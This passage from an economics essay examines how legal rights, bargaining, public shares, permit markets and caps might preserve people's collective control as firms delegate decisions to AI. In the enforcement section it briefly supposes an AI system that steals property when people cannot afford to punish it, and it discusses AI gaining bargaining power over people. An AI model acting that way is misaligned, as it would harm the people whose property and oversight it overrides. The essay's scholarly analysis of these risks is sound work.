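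Influence is more like the animals of the plains, because nobody could have separated out one townsperson's share of what the retailer's eight buyers did. A law would have to assign ownership of something easier to identify, and the table compares three candidates.

| What people might own | Income | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Their data | Usually small payments | Some, if they can jointly set conditions on its use |
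| Shares in AI companies | Dividends, perhaps large ones | Little, unless the shares carry enough votes to change decisions |
| A right to have a human decide | None, unless they sell it | The most direct, while they keep it and competent people remain to decide |

The third right would let a job applicant or supplier insist that a person make the decision. European Union data protection law already includes a limited version of this right for important decisions about individuals. A firm may still use a machine if the individual explicitly consents, but it must then offer human review on request. To protect the townspeople, the right would also have to cover decisions about the whole firm, such as whether the retailer keeps a human buyer.

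### Sale, compensation or a ban on sale

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, use the word "entitlement" for the law's choice of whose interest prevails, for example a polluter's or that of the neighbours who want clean air. The law must also choose how to protect the entitlement:

- Under a property rule, others can obtain it only by paying a price that the holder accepts.
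- Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it without the holder's consent if they pay an amount that the state sets.
- Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it, at least in some circumstances.

All three can apply to the same house. A buyer needs the owner's consent, the government may take the house for a public project if it pays compensation, and a court may cancel a sale that the owner agreed to while drunk.

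Liability rules are useful when consent is too hard to get. In an example from Calabresi and Melamed, a town wants a park on land that belongs to 1,000 people. The owners value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total, and the park is worth $10 million to the town. A sale could benefit everyone, but if enough owners hold out for part of the extra $2 million, they may together ask for more than the town will pay. Compulsory purchase at a fixed price avoids this.

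But compensation is a poor way to protect collective control. In the example of the million firms, a court would have to value a loss of a tenth of a cent for each of 100 million people. The money would also arrive after people had lost the ability to correct their institutions, and it might not buy that ability back. A liability rule suits costs that a court can measure, such as training staff to take work back from AI.

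A property rule works badly when one person's sale harms others, although it has the advantage of letting people name their own price. Calabresi and Melamed describe a landowner who sells to a polluter. The neighbours suffer, but there are too many of them to organise and pay the owner not to sell. The state could tax such sales according to the harm, but if the tax would be so high that nobody would pay it, banning the sale achieves the same result with less work. They also accept a ban where the harm to others is serious but nobody can value it objectively, and where people want to protect themselves from temptation, as they do when they pass a bill of rights. Each of these reasons for a ban applies to at least part of collective control.

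A ban may also serve narrower interests. Calabresi and Melamed warn that people sometimes defend a ban on other grounds when its real purpose is to benefit a particular group. If nobody could sell the right to a human decision, the professionals whom firms had to keep employing to make those decisions would be among those who benefited.

### How a majority can sell control for almost nothing

The harm that sellers do to one another is easiest to see when people vote. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives an example in which three neighbours own a green area that a developer wants to buy cheaply and build on. The sale needs two votes out of three. Suppose the sale would cost each neighbour $10,000 in lost enjoyment. The developer offers each of them one cent for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive. The table shows what one neighbour gains or loses.

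| How the other two vote | This neighbour votes no | This neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | +$0.01 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −$10,000 + $10,000 + $0.01 = +$0.01 |
| Both yes | −$10,000 | −$9,999.99 |

Each neighbour is always a cent better off voting yes, so all three do. Because the vote is unanimous, no single vote was decisive, and the developer owes three cents. The neighbours have lost $30,000 between them, so if the developer gains only $12,000 from the project, everyone together is $18,000 worse off. A single owner who stood to lose the whole $30,000 would have refused any offer the developer could afford.

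Dal Bó finds the same result for committees of any size and for every voting rule short of unanimity. A key condition in the published version (Dal Bó 2007) is that the buyer can pay differently for decisive votes. According to the 2004 version, the buyer cannot get control for free if the voters can make binding agreements with one another, or if each suffers for voting the wrong way, for instance through a bad conscience or a lost seat. A rival buyer also raises the price, but even a small cost of entering the contest may keep rivals out.

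In a large group, a company buying rights may not even need to make special payments for decisive votes. A law might let the retailer remove its last human buyer only if it holds rights from more than half of the town's 40,000 residents. Each resident owns one right for the coming year and values the influence at 50 cents, so the influence is worth $20,000 to the town. The retailer would save $5,000 by removing the buyer, and it offers one cent for each right.

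1. A resident's refusal matters only if exactly 20,000 of the others sell.
2. If she thinks the chance of this is one in a thousand, keeping her right protects influence worth 50 cents ÷ 1,000, or a twentieth of a cent.
3. She gets a whole cent for selling, so she sells.
4. Others reason in the same way, and the retailer obtains the 20,001 rights it needs for about $200.

The town loses $20,000 worth of influence so that the retailer can save $5,000. The 19,999 residents who kept their rights lose as much influence as those who sold, and their rights are now worthless. Anyone who expects the retailer to succeed therefore has a reason to sell quickly. In *Contracting with Externalities*, Segal (1999) analyses the general case, in which one party contracts separately with many others and each contract affects the rest. If the offers are public, the inefficiency comes from the harm to people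 who do not sign. A 1997 draft by Segal adds that, under certain technical conditions, a large group behaves as though no member's decision could change the outcome.

Real residents might behave better than this. If each wanted at least a dollar to make up for feeling that they had let down their neighbours, the rights would cost more than $20,000 and the retailer would not buy them. That feeling is probably weaker when people sell by clicking a box in the terms of a loyalty card.

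Competition between buyers helps less than one might expect. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) compares campaign promises, which only the winning party has to keep, with payments that rival parties make for votes in advance. Suppose control is worth $10 million to one company and $9 million to another. If only the winner pays, the second company can safely bid up to $9 million, so the first has to offer about that much. If both have to pay for the votes they buy, the second company would lose money on a failed bid, so it may stay out and let the first buy control cheaply. Dekel and colleagues find that voters tend to receive substantially more from promises than from advance payments. Either method can put the wrong party in charge, and higher payments still give voters only income.

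Making rights in human influence tradable could therefore speed up the loss. At present, the retailer can ignore the townspeople completely only after most other employers have also stopped needing them, which may take decades. With tradable rights, it could buy their influence in a week. The sellers would find it harder to complain afterwards, because they had agreed to the sale. If the rights were permanent, the sale would also bind people not yet born. Demsetz expects private landowners to consider later generations, because future demand affects what the land is worth today. But an owner who can get only a cent for her right to influence has almost no financial reason to keep it for her grandchildren.

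This is a strong argument for treating such rights like votes, which democracies do not let people sell. But a ban on sale does not stop people from giving influence away, as a voter does when she lets a chatbot choose her candidates. Likewise, if a machine answers a loan application in a minute and a human takes six weeks, few applicants will insist on the human. The bank may then employ so few loan officers that the right to a human decision means little. To prevent this, the law would have to impose a duty on the bank as well as give the applicant a right.

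### Data that other people can also supply

Data is the most familiar candidate for ownership. If people owned the data they produce, AI companies would have to ask them for it and perhaps pay. But one person's data often reveals facts about others. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues show in *Too Much Data* (2022) that this can lead people to sell too much data at too low a price.

Two hypothetical sisters, Ana and Bea, have similar habits and incomes, and each would pay $10 to stop an insurer from predicting her behaviour. Data from either sister lets the insurer predict the other's behaviour well enough to cause $8 of that $10 loss. If each expects the other to sell, each has only $2 of privacy left to protect and will accept anything above $2. The insurer then pays them little more than $4 in total, and they lose privacy worth $20.

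As with the town's rights, each person who sells her data gives the others less reason to refuse. Demsetz describes a similar problem with land that everyone may use. A farmer can pay an engineer to stop building a dam, but the engineer cannot promise that nobody else will build one. Likewise, a person who withholds her data cannot promise that nobody similar will supply theirs. Owning her data may give her a small income but little influence over what AI companies do.

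Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that people who produce information should bargain as a group. These people include journalists, researchers and artists, as well as consumers and local or religious communities. They argue that competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of producing one more unit, which for information is close to zero. Copyright, secrecy and the difficulty of extracting useful insights have kept some prices higher. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to weaken these barriers, so that most of the value goes to whoever has the capital to process information on a large scale. At the extreme, they foresee a "capital singularity", in which one or very few actors hold nearly all financial and market power.

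Under their plan, organisations that producers trust would negotiate with AI companies for large groups. Suppose an AI company can easily replace any one of 1,000 local newspapers but would lose $5 million a year if it had none of them. A newspaper that negotiates alone might get $10. An association that can withhold all 1,000 could ask for up to $5 million. It would also weigh an offer against what its members could lose together, which a single seller has no reason to do.

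Such an association could also negotiate terms other than payment. Vincent and colleagues list reporting duties and limits on how companies use AI products. Newspapers could, for example, refuse to supply a company unless it let their journalists examine how its products answered questions about elections. That would preserve some influence over an important part of public life, which a royalty alone would not do.

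The plan has several weak points, some of which Vincent and colleagues address. Competition law may treat an association of sellers as a cartel, so they want governments to state clearly that such groups are legal. AI companies may scrape material instead of paying for it, so producers would have to publish in ways that make scraping harder. Outsiders are more difficult to deal with. If 200 of the 1,000 newspapers stay out and report most of the same facts, the company can do without the other 800. The association also loses power if AI companies can generate good training data themselves. It offers little to the retailer's eight buyers once the agent has learned their work, because nobody needs their information any longer.

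Vincent and colleagues prefer bargaining to regulation alone, partly because AI companies can use their political power to weaken rules and partly because rules are hard to coordinate across countries. But their plan also needs help from governments, which the same companies could lobby against.

### Public shares in AI companies

Shares in AI companies could provide much more income than data could. Senator Sanders's bill, for example, would place half the stock of the largest AI companies in a public fund. If AI companies came to earn a large part of national income, the fund could support people who no longer had wages.

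Half the stock would not necessarily bring half the votes. Consider a company whose founders own 20 million shares with ten votes each, while other investors own 80 million shares with one vote each. It issues 100 million ordinary shares to the public fund. The fund then owns half the company, but its share of the votes is

100 ÷ (200 + 80 + 100) = about 26 per cent.

The founders still have about 53 per cent and can outvote everyone else. A law meant to preserve influence would have to specify votes as well as shares.

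Even a majority of the votes gives only distant control. Demsetz observes that shareholders really own only their shares, while the president and a few other executives control the corporation. Shareholders who dislike what the managers do can easily sell, which protects their money. But a citizen who sells her shares in an AI company still lives in a society that depends on its products.

The distance between ownership and control may grow if AI systems also manage companies. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", that people own and AI systems run. The human owner gives an AI manager a digital certificate, which the manager needs to sign contracts and spend the company's money. This is meant to make clear who answers for an AI agent's actions, and it might do that well. But under this arrangement, people could own every company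 in a country while making very few of its decisions.

A public fund could still do some things that separate buyers cannot. In the earlier example, a vendor that let suppliers appeal to a human buyer lost customers because the feature cost each retailer $2,000 a year. A fund with enough votes in all the leading vendors could make them all include the feature, so that none gained by leaving it out. Smaller and foreign vendors could still undercut them.

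But the fund's managers would have a financial reason not to insist. If one firm's delegation brings a vendor $10,000 in profit and the fund owns half the vendor, the fund gains $5,000. The public's loss of control, $100,000 in the example of the million firms, would not appear in the fund's accounts. A law could require the managers to consider that loss, but someone would have to supervise them. If ministers supervised them, the fund would make the state more powerful, which might help citizens only as long as citizens could control their ministers.

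Giving the shares directly to citizens would avoid this, but it would bring back the problem that citizens can sell them. When Russia privatised state companies in the early 1990s, it gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares, and many quickly sold their vouchers for very little. Poverty and uncertainty about the vouchers' value played a large part in these sales, so citizens in other circumstances might be less willing to sell. If citizens could not sell their shares, they would at least keep the dividends. To have much influence, they would also need an organisation that could vote their shares together on their behalf and that they could dismiss.

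### Who enforces the rights

Any of these rights would be useless without enforcement. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a large man who wants a cabbage from his smaller neighbour's patch will get it unless the state steps in. Shared property also needs enforcement, because a strong person can keep a weak one away from communal cabbages. Econlib's *Toward a Constitutional Theory of Property Rights* argues that Demsetz's theory implicitly assumes that the institutions that make property possible already exist.

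Rights meant to preserve collective control face a serious difficulty, because the public's ability to make courts and governments enforce them is part of that control. If people lose that ability, their rights may remain in law but no longer protect them.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, explains simply when a strong party respects a weaker one's property. In his example, an AI system can either buy or steal zinc that people own. If it steals, people will punish it only if punishment costs them less than letting the theft go. If a theft does $100 of harm and punishing it costs $60, the threat of punishment is believable, so the AI system buys the zinc. If punishing it costs $150, people will let the theft go, so the AI system steals. Thompson's AI system disobeys people, unlike the products in the retailer's case, but the reasoning applies equally to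 a company or government that citizens can no longer punish.

Thompson argues that people may avoid the worst even then, for three reasons:

- They may be able to move to a rival power. Each power then has to limit what it takes, or it will lose the people who produce it.
- A power without rivals may prefer to tax people year after year. If it can take $100 once and $20 a year after that, or $60 every year, it will choose the $60 as long as it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's.
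- A power that expects only one chance to take anything gains little from people who produce just enough to live on. It may have to pay them in advance to produce more.

These possibilities make total confiscation less likely, but the second would leave people with no control. Thompson compares such a ruler to a rational autocrat, who leaves people enough to stay productive. People under this ruler would be like the generous king's subjects, except that their ruler would be acting out of self-interest.

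All three reasons also assume that people produce something the strong party wants, whereas the argument about gradual disempowerment starts from the possibility that AI replaces their work. Thompson replies that even an AI system that is better at everything may leave some tasks to people, because its time is more valuable elsewhere. That is plausible while computing power is scarce, but the work might not pay enough to live on. Thompson also considers an AI system that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect. People might then pay it to do less harm, but only if they owned something it wanted.

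Enforcement may last longer when powerful people rely on the same law. The founders of an AI company need courts to protect their own shares, and a court that let them cancel a pensioner's shares would make all shares less secure. Hardly anyone powerful depends on the right to have a human read a loan application, so a government could abolish it with little resistance from powerful people. Shares may therefore be the easiest rights to enforce, but they mostly preserve income. The right to a human reader preserves influence most directly and may need the most public support to survive.

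## Bargaining over the loss

People who can enforce their rights can sometimes make a deal with whoever harms them. In the tannery example, one more hide earned the tannery $10 and cost the fishers $15. If the tannery is free to pollute, the fishers can pay it $12 not to make the hide, and both sides gain. If the fishers have a right to clean water, they would want at least $15 to allow the hide, which is more than the tannery would earn from it. The hide goes unmade in both cases, and the law determines only whether the fishers have to pay to prevent it.

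Economists call the general form of this result the Coase theorem. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, gives a version that he considers logically valid. If people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will use resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights at the start. The outcome will be exactly the same whoever holds the rights only if, roughly, people's wealth also does not affect what they would pay. Coase never offered a theorem; George Stigler named it in a 1966 textbook. Coase devoted about two thirds of his article to the real world, where bargaining is costly. Textbook writers still disagree about the theorem's value in practice. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) count six environmental textbooks that treat it as a curiosity with little practical use, and eight that take a different view.

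In practice, a bargain of this kind is most likely to succeed when there are few parties, they know who holds the right and what is at stake, negotiating takes little time or money, and somebody will enforce the agreement.

### Unclear rights and disputed harm

Nobody has a clear right to the influence that people lose when a firm delegates. A legislature could create such a right, but in the example of the million firms, the result would depend heavily on who received it. Suppose each of the 100 million people could forbid any delegation. A firm that would gain $280,000 by delegating ought to do so, because the harm to the public is only $100,000. But it would need 100 million signatures, and any one person could hold out for most of the $180,000 surplus, so there would be too little delegation. If firms could instead delegate as they pleased, the public would have to organise a payment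 to stop them, and if it could not, there would be too much delegation.

The two sides also need some idea of the harm. The fishers can count dead fish, but people disagree about what their lost influence is worth, or whether they have lost any. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, argue that taxes and bargaining both work badly when people disagree like this. They propose payments with two components, the gap between a firm's action and the market average, and a price tied to some outcome that everyone can observe.

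Suppose a firm delegates 60 per cent of its decisions to AI when the average is 50 per cent. If many hospitals later fail their week without AI, the firm pays $1,000 for each percentage point above the average, or $10,000, and firms below the average receive the money. If the hospitals pass, nobody pays. The firms would not have to agree on the harm in advance. But somebody would have to collect the money years later, when the firms that owed it might be much more powerful.

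### Why each person would rather not pay

If each of the 100 million people paid $100, together they could pay all one million firms the $10 billion needed to give up their gains. Each person would keep control worth $1,000 and so be $900 better off. But one person's $100 covers only a hundredth of one firm's price and protects only a thousandth of a cent's worth of her own control, so she does better to keep her money and let the others pay.

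The organisers could cancel the deal unless everyone paid, which would give each person a reason to contribute. But if each had a one-in-a-million chance of forgetting, about 100 people would forget, and the deal would collapse. The threat is also hard to believe, because people who had raised $9,999,999,900 would be unlikely to give up over a missing $100.

Dixit and Olson (1997) argue in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that earlier accounts of the theorem missed what "voluntary" implies. People first decide separately whether to take part, and then only those who take part bargain with one another. The table applies this to the million firms. Members will pay a firm $10,000 to keep its staff only if keeping the staff is worth at least $10,000 to them in total, which requires 10 million members.

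| People who join | Each member pays | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $100 | $900 | (no outsiders) |
| 50 million | $200 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 20 million | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 11 million | $909 | $91 | $1,000 |
| 5 million | $0 (no deal) | $0 | $0 |

Outsiders always do at least as well as members, so people have a reason to leave until only about 10 million remain. One more departure would then end the deal, which gives members a reason to stay. But each of them is paying almost $1,000 to keep control worth $1,000, so the bother of attending a meeting would be enough to deter them. In Dixit and Olson's own model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs rule out the efficient one.

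Firms that try to limit automation together face the same difficulty. In the layoff model, five firms cut back on automation and the other five did not. Two parties can usually avoid this problem. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that two players who are free to make contracts reach an efficient result, but three or more may fail to when joining the talks is voluntary.

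The problem can arise even when members can exclude outsiders. Suppose ten retailers consider founding a school to train human buyers. One stays away, expecting to buy places cheaply after the others have paid for the building. If enough of them think this way, nobody founds the school. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples of this kind in which the only equilibrium is inefficient, although rights are clear and bargaining is free.

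Later work gives more reason for hope. According to *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (2022), everyone may end up joining if the parties can renegotiate. People also contribute to shared causes out of conscience or habit, though these motives might well be too weak to get 100 million strangers to pay a voluntary levy.

Private information makes agreement even harder. Suppose half the population values its control at $50 a year and the other half at $1,950, so that the average is still $1,000, and nobody can tell who is who. The deal costs $100 a head. If it must leave nobody worse off, the organisers can charge people in the first group no more than $50 each. People in the second group can pay the same by claiming to belong to the first, and they have little reason not to, since one person's answer has almost no chance of deciding whether the deal goes ahead.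 The organisers therefore raise about $50 a head, or $5 billion, which is half of what they need, even though the deal is worth $100 billion.

In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) study groups in which everyone must agree to a change and each person's valuation is private and independent of the others'. They prove that, under very mild further conditions, the chance that the group makes an efficient change falls to zero as the group grows. If one person's valuation reveals something about another's, cleverly designed rules can do better.

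A government can avoid the difficulty by making everyone pay $100. Half the people would then be $50 worse off and the other half $1,850 better off, a net gain of $90 billion. But this would be a tax, and some people would pay it against their will. Taking away the votes of those who refused to pay would destroy part of the collective control the deal was meant to protect. Paying firms not to delegate would also attract people who start firms just to collect $10,000 a year.

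AI vendors have a much easier task because they sell to one firm at a time. According to *The Freedom to Contract and the Free-Rider Problem*, many people are likely to sign such contracts even when the overall damage to society is considerable.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even a population that bargained as a single party might be unable to make a safe deal. Suppose better AI raises each firm's gain from delegating to $300,000 a year, or $300 billion in total, while the public still loses control worth $100 billion. The owners could pay each person $2,000 a year, or $200 billion in total, and keep the other $100 billion. Everyone would gain, so people might sensibly accept if they could rely on the promised payments.

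But the payments have to continue after people have given up their control. The owners could then save $200 billion a year by breaking their promise to pay, and people could no longer vote in a government that would enforce it. Anyone who foresees this will refuse the offer, even though both sides would gain if the owners kept their word.

Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not A Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that people who hold political power often fail to choose efficient policies because they cannot bind their own future actions. A political version of the Coase theorem would imply that they do choose such policies, because they and everyone else could then share the gains. But no outside body can hold the people who control the state to such a deal in the way that a court can make a retailer pay its supplier.

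This does not rule out every bargain. In the $10 billion buyout, people pay and firms keep their staff one year at a time. A firm that broke the agreement would lose its next payment, and if people stopped paying, firms could start delegating. The main obstacle is therefore free riding, which a government can overcome by collecting the money as a tax. Commitment becomes the decisive obstacle when people give up control first and depend on others' promises afterwards. It also affects a firm's promise to rehire people if delegation goes badly, since the public may no longer be able to hold the firm to it.

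A lump sum would help somewhat. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, $2,000 a year for ever is worth $40,000 today, and the owners could pay that before anyone gave up control. People would still need courts to protect the money. They could also hand over control in stages and stop if the owners missed a payment, but that would protect them only while they had enough control left to stop.

Sharing power is a more reliable way to make a promise believable, because the people who gain power can enforce the promise themselves. A laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* gives this idea some support. Participants reached better collective outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them meant redistributing political power. However, participants in a laboratory risk far less than a ruling group does, and the experimenter enforces the rules.

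### AI agents as bargainers

AI could make bargaining much cheaper. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everyone has a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them instantly. (Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity.) In one of his examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's agent asks a high price for accepting diesel fumes, and the truck's agent either pays the residents or chooses another route. The agents of 10,000 people near a factory could also immediately form a coalition and name one price for more pollution.

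In *The Coasean singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026) also expect AI agents to dramatically reduce transaction costs. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for a British research agency, writes that these costs are already collapsing. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a small trial, inspired partly by Krier's essay, in which AI agents propose dinners and negotiate community decisions on behalf of people at an event.

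Easier bargaining could increase collective control. Holcombe argues that political elites are the people who can bargain with one another easily, while the difficulty of bargaining keeps everyone else out of the deals that produce public policy. An AI agent that attended every public hearing on a townsperson's behalf could give them some of the access a large company has now. Krier suggests public vouchers so that poor people can have such agents too, and wants equal votes instead of payments to settle some community questions.

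He also proposes a way to deal with people who hold out for extreme prices. Homeowners facing a developer could form a club in which each privately enters the lowest price she would accept, and software turns these prices into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Anyone who asks too much risks losing the deal, and those who repeatedly ask too much would pay a fee based on the price they claim. This might work well for a hundred homeowners.

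Bargaining through AI agents would work less well for 100 million people who have to contribute money. Mailath and Postlewaite's result does not depend on talks being slow or expensive, so faster talks would not remove it. A loyal agent would advise its owner not to pay $100, because her payment would protect only a thousandth of a cent's worth of her own control. Krier expects competition to favour agents that serve their users loyally, and loyal agents might free ride more consistently than people do. Because they would never forget a payment, a deal that requires everyone to pay would be less likely to fail by accident, but it would still fail if one person in the 100 million did not want it.

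Some parties may not want to bargain at all. In *Coasean Keep-away*, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers examine transaction costs that parties create on purpose. A firm that did not want to hear from the townspeople could tell its agent to ignore theirs.

Krier accepts that people would still have to decide politically who holds which rights at the start, and that the state would have to enforce the agents' contracts. He also concedes that rulers can always break their promises. His countermeasures include public records of deals, automated audits and automated settlement of disputes. These would make cheating easier to see, but that helps only if the people who see it can still punish it. An automated audit office would also have fewer officials who could refuse an improper order.

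Bargaining through an AI agent is itself a form of delegation. If the town's residents let their agents negotiate with the retailer's agent over how many human buyers it keeps, they gain control only if they can understand the agreement, reject it and change their agents. Negotiations too fast for anyone to follow would leave the residents with less control.

The supplier of the agents also matters. Shahidi and colleagues expect a lot to depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several. If the retailer's vendor also supplied the residents' agents, the vendor would earn more when the retailer delegated more. Krier expects unhappy users to switch providers with almost no difficulty. That seems plausible for an agent that books meetings, but less so for one that has learned its owner's preferences over ten years, unless the law lets the owner take that record to a new provider.

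### Bargaining without leverage

Even if negotiating were easy and promises were reliable, people might not get a good bargain. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that as AI becomes more capable, the mutual need between people and AI can no longer be relied on to benefit both, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. That may be less than people had before AI existed.

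Most of the paper is about AI systems with goals of their own. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni says, the other party is the people who control it, and the question becomes how much they care about everyone else. This second reading fits products that do what their buyers want. For owners who do not care about others at all, his model gives a condition that must hold before any deal they would accept can leave other people better off than they were before AI:

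*x* < (1 − θ) + γ

Here *x* is the share of all resources that other people need to be as well off as before. θ is the fraction of full output that the owners' AI can produce without those people, so 1 − θ measures how much the owners depend on them. γ is the damage, as a fraction of full output, that those people can do to the owners if talks fail.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive, so that in Mohseni's formula people need only 20 per cent of them. If the AI can produce 70 per cent of full output alone and people can destroy nothing, the right-hand side is 0.30 and a good deal exists. If the AI can produce 95 per cent alone and people can destroy 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.10 and no good deal exists.

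People may do badly even when a good deal is possible. Owners with nearly all the bargaining power need to offer only what keeps people working or what people would have if talks failed, whichever is more. If failed talks would leave people with half of what they had before AI, they might get only that much from a deal.

People also lose leverage when others can replace them, as the newspapers do when they negotiate alone. In the model, when several groups are identical, each gets only what it would have without a deal, however much the owners need the work. In an example Mohseni computes, a small group that controls what AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain, stays better off than before until AI is almost independent. Everyone else loses that protection much earlier.

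Mohseni also considers people who value control as well as goods. Suppose the owners have nearly all the bargaining power and no increase in consumption could make up for losing all control. People are then better off than before only if

α ≥ ρ*g*/(ρ*g* + *c*),

where α is the weight that owners give to other people's welfare, *c* is the weight that people give to control, *g* is how well the owners achieve their own goals, and ρ is how likely people are to correct the owners when they have full control. With *g* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.4, owners must give others a weight of at least 0.5 if ρ is 0.5. If people's oversight becomes fully effective and ρ rises to 1, the required weight rises to about 0.67, because owners then have more to lose by accepting it. A growing economy makes people cheaper to feed and house, but it does not remove this requirement.

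Mohseni assumes rather than proves that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, bargains harder and can harm them more if talks fail, while people can do less damage in return. He acknowledges that people might keep finding new tasks for which AI needs them. If owners could get everything they wanted without taking anything from others, failed talks would not harm people. The model compares outcomes only with life before AI, so a deal can pass its test while giving people very little of the gains.

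The commitment problem also arises in a two-period version of the model, where people may halt AI development because they expect worse terms later, even when both sides could gain from continuing. A binding promise would prevent that loss. Mohseni recommends creating ways to enforce such promises while people can still call a halt, since any terms they negotiate later will reflect their weaker position.

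## Limits and shared rules instead of prices

If a legislature cannot put a price on lost control and does not expect 100 million people to bargain over it, it can limit delegation directly. It might cap the number of firms that hand a task to AI, or require a person to make certain decisions. Such limits bind everyone, so nobody can free ride. But lawmakers have to choose where to set them, usually without knowing what firms would gain by delegating more.

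### When a cap is safer than a tax

Economists tend to prefer taxes to quotas, but Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) found no general reason to. With complete knowledge, a government could get the same result from either. The choice matters when the government is unsure how much firms gain from delegating to AI, because a tax then leaves the amount of delegation uncertain, while a quota fixes it. In Weitzman's example, an emergency rescue needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them would be inefficient, since some can fly more cheaply than others. But if the government offers a price for each flight, too few planes may come.

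Suppose the million firms' gains from delegating are spread evenly between $0 and $20,000. As in the threshold example, the public loses nothing until 600,000 firms have delegated, and then loses $100 billion a year. The government aims for 500,000 to leave a margin of safety. The table shows how many firms delegate if the government has misjudged their gains.

| What firms really gain | Tax of $10,000 | Cap of 500,000 |
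|---|---|---|
| As expected | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| $5,000 more each | 750,000 | 500,000 |
| $5,000 less each | 250,000 | 500,000 |

In the second row, the tax lets firms cross the threshold, which costs the public $100 billion a year. The cap prevents almost 100,000 further delegations that would have been safe, but these are worth only about $1.4 billion.

The tax does better than the cap if each delegation costs the public $10,000, however many there are. Each firm then delegates only if its gain exceeds the harm it causes, even if the government has misjudged the gains. The cap blocks 250,000 worthwhile delegations when gains are high and allows 250,000 that do more harm than good when gains are low. Either mistake costs $625 million a year.

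Weitzman's main formula covers the cases in between. Applied to delegation, it is

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²).

Here *c* is how quickly the gain from one more delegation falls as more firms delegate, *b* is how quickly the harm from one more delegation rises, and σ² is the average squared error in the government's estimate of the gains. In the example, *c* is 2 cents per firm and σ² is 5,000², or 25 million. If the harm from one more delegation stays constant, *b* is zero and the tax is better by $625 million a year. If *b* is 6 cents per firm, the cap is better by $1.25 billion a year. The formula is an approximation for smooth curves, so it gives only a rough idea of what happens at a sudden threshold.

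Uncertainty about the harm itself does not appear in the formula because it worsens a tax and a cap about equally. Not knowing where the threshold lies is therefore not by itself a reason to choose a cap. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between one and a million firms, each delegation adds the same expected harm, which suits a tax. But if people know that it lies between 550,000 and 650,000, the expected harm of one more delegation jumps from zero to $1 million at 550,000, and a cap just below that number is much safer. The case for a cap thus depends on some evidence about where control would fail, perhaps from drills in which hospitals and ministries work without AI.

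Weitzman adds that a quota has a further advantage when the cost of holding back and the benefit of doing so tend to be high at the same time. This could easily happen with AI, because a more capable system gives firms more reason to delegate and may also make it harder for people to take the work back. Under a fixed tax, delegation would then increase just when it did the most harm.

A cap on delegation may still limit the wrong thing. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) describe later work by Weitzman, who prefers a tax for fisheries where nobody knows how quickly the fish will multiply, because a fixed catch does not guarantee that enough fish remain. Similarly, a cap of 500,000 firms may be safe only while colleges keep training people. Scarcity makes fish more expensive to catch, which discourages fishing, but it raises experts' wages, which encourages firms to replace them. Requiring a minimum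 number of qualified staff at each hospital would protect expertise more directly. Such limits may also have to change over time, as in the model of knowledge collapse, where a near-moratorium on AI advice could give way to a looser cap.

### Permits that firms can trade

Under a plain cap, officials have to decide which firms may delegate. They could instead let firms trade permits, so that those with the most to gain buy from the rest. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a permit market for AI similar to existing carbon markets. Bornstein and Bedi want companies to use computing more efficiently, which would reduce emissions and help smaller companies and academics compete. Their permits cover only the computing that runs finished models for users, not training.

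Each company would receive free allowances according to the formula

allowances = computing used × benchmark × assistance factor.

The benchmark is the energy the regulator allows for each unit of computing, and the assistance factor is normally 1. A company that uses 100 units of computing, with a benchmark of 1, gets 100 allowances. If it needs only half the benchmark energy, it can sell 50 allowances or do twice as much computing. If its computing doubles, its allowances eventually double too. Bornstein and Bedi chose this rule partly so that companies would not move abroad, but as a result the scheme sets no fixed limit on how much AI people use.

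They also prove that companies would compute less under the scheme. In their model, a company uses (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) units of computing without the scheme and (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)) with it, where *a* is the cost of a unit, *b* is the price of a permit for it, and *k* describes how computing improves performance. With *k* at 1, *a* at 0.01 and *b* at 0.03, use falls from 10 units to 5. But the proof assumes that each company's allowances are fixed. If more computing brings more allowances, companies have less reason to economise.

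Less computing would not necessarily mean less delegation either. If the retailer's agent needed half as much computing, it would still choose all the suppliers. Bornstein and Bedi worry that a few companies could gain unchecked power over society, and they hope permit sales would keep smaller rivals in business. That might spread control among more vendors without returning any to the people affected by what the vendors' customers decide.

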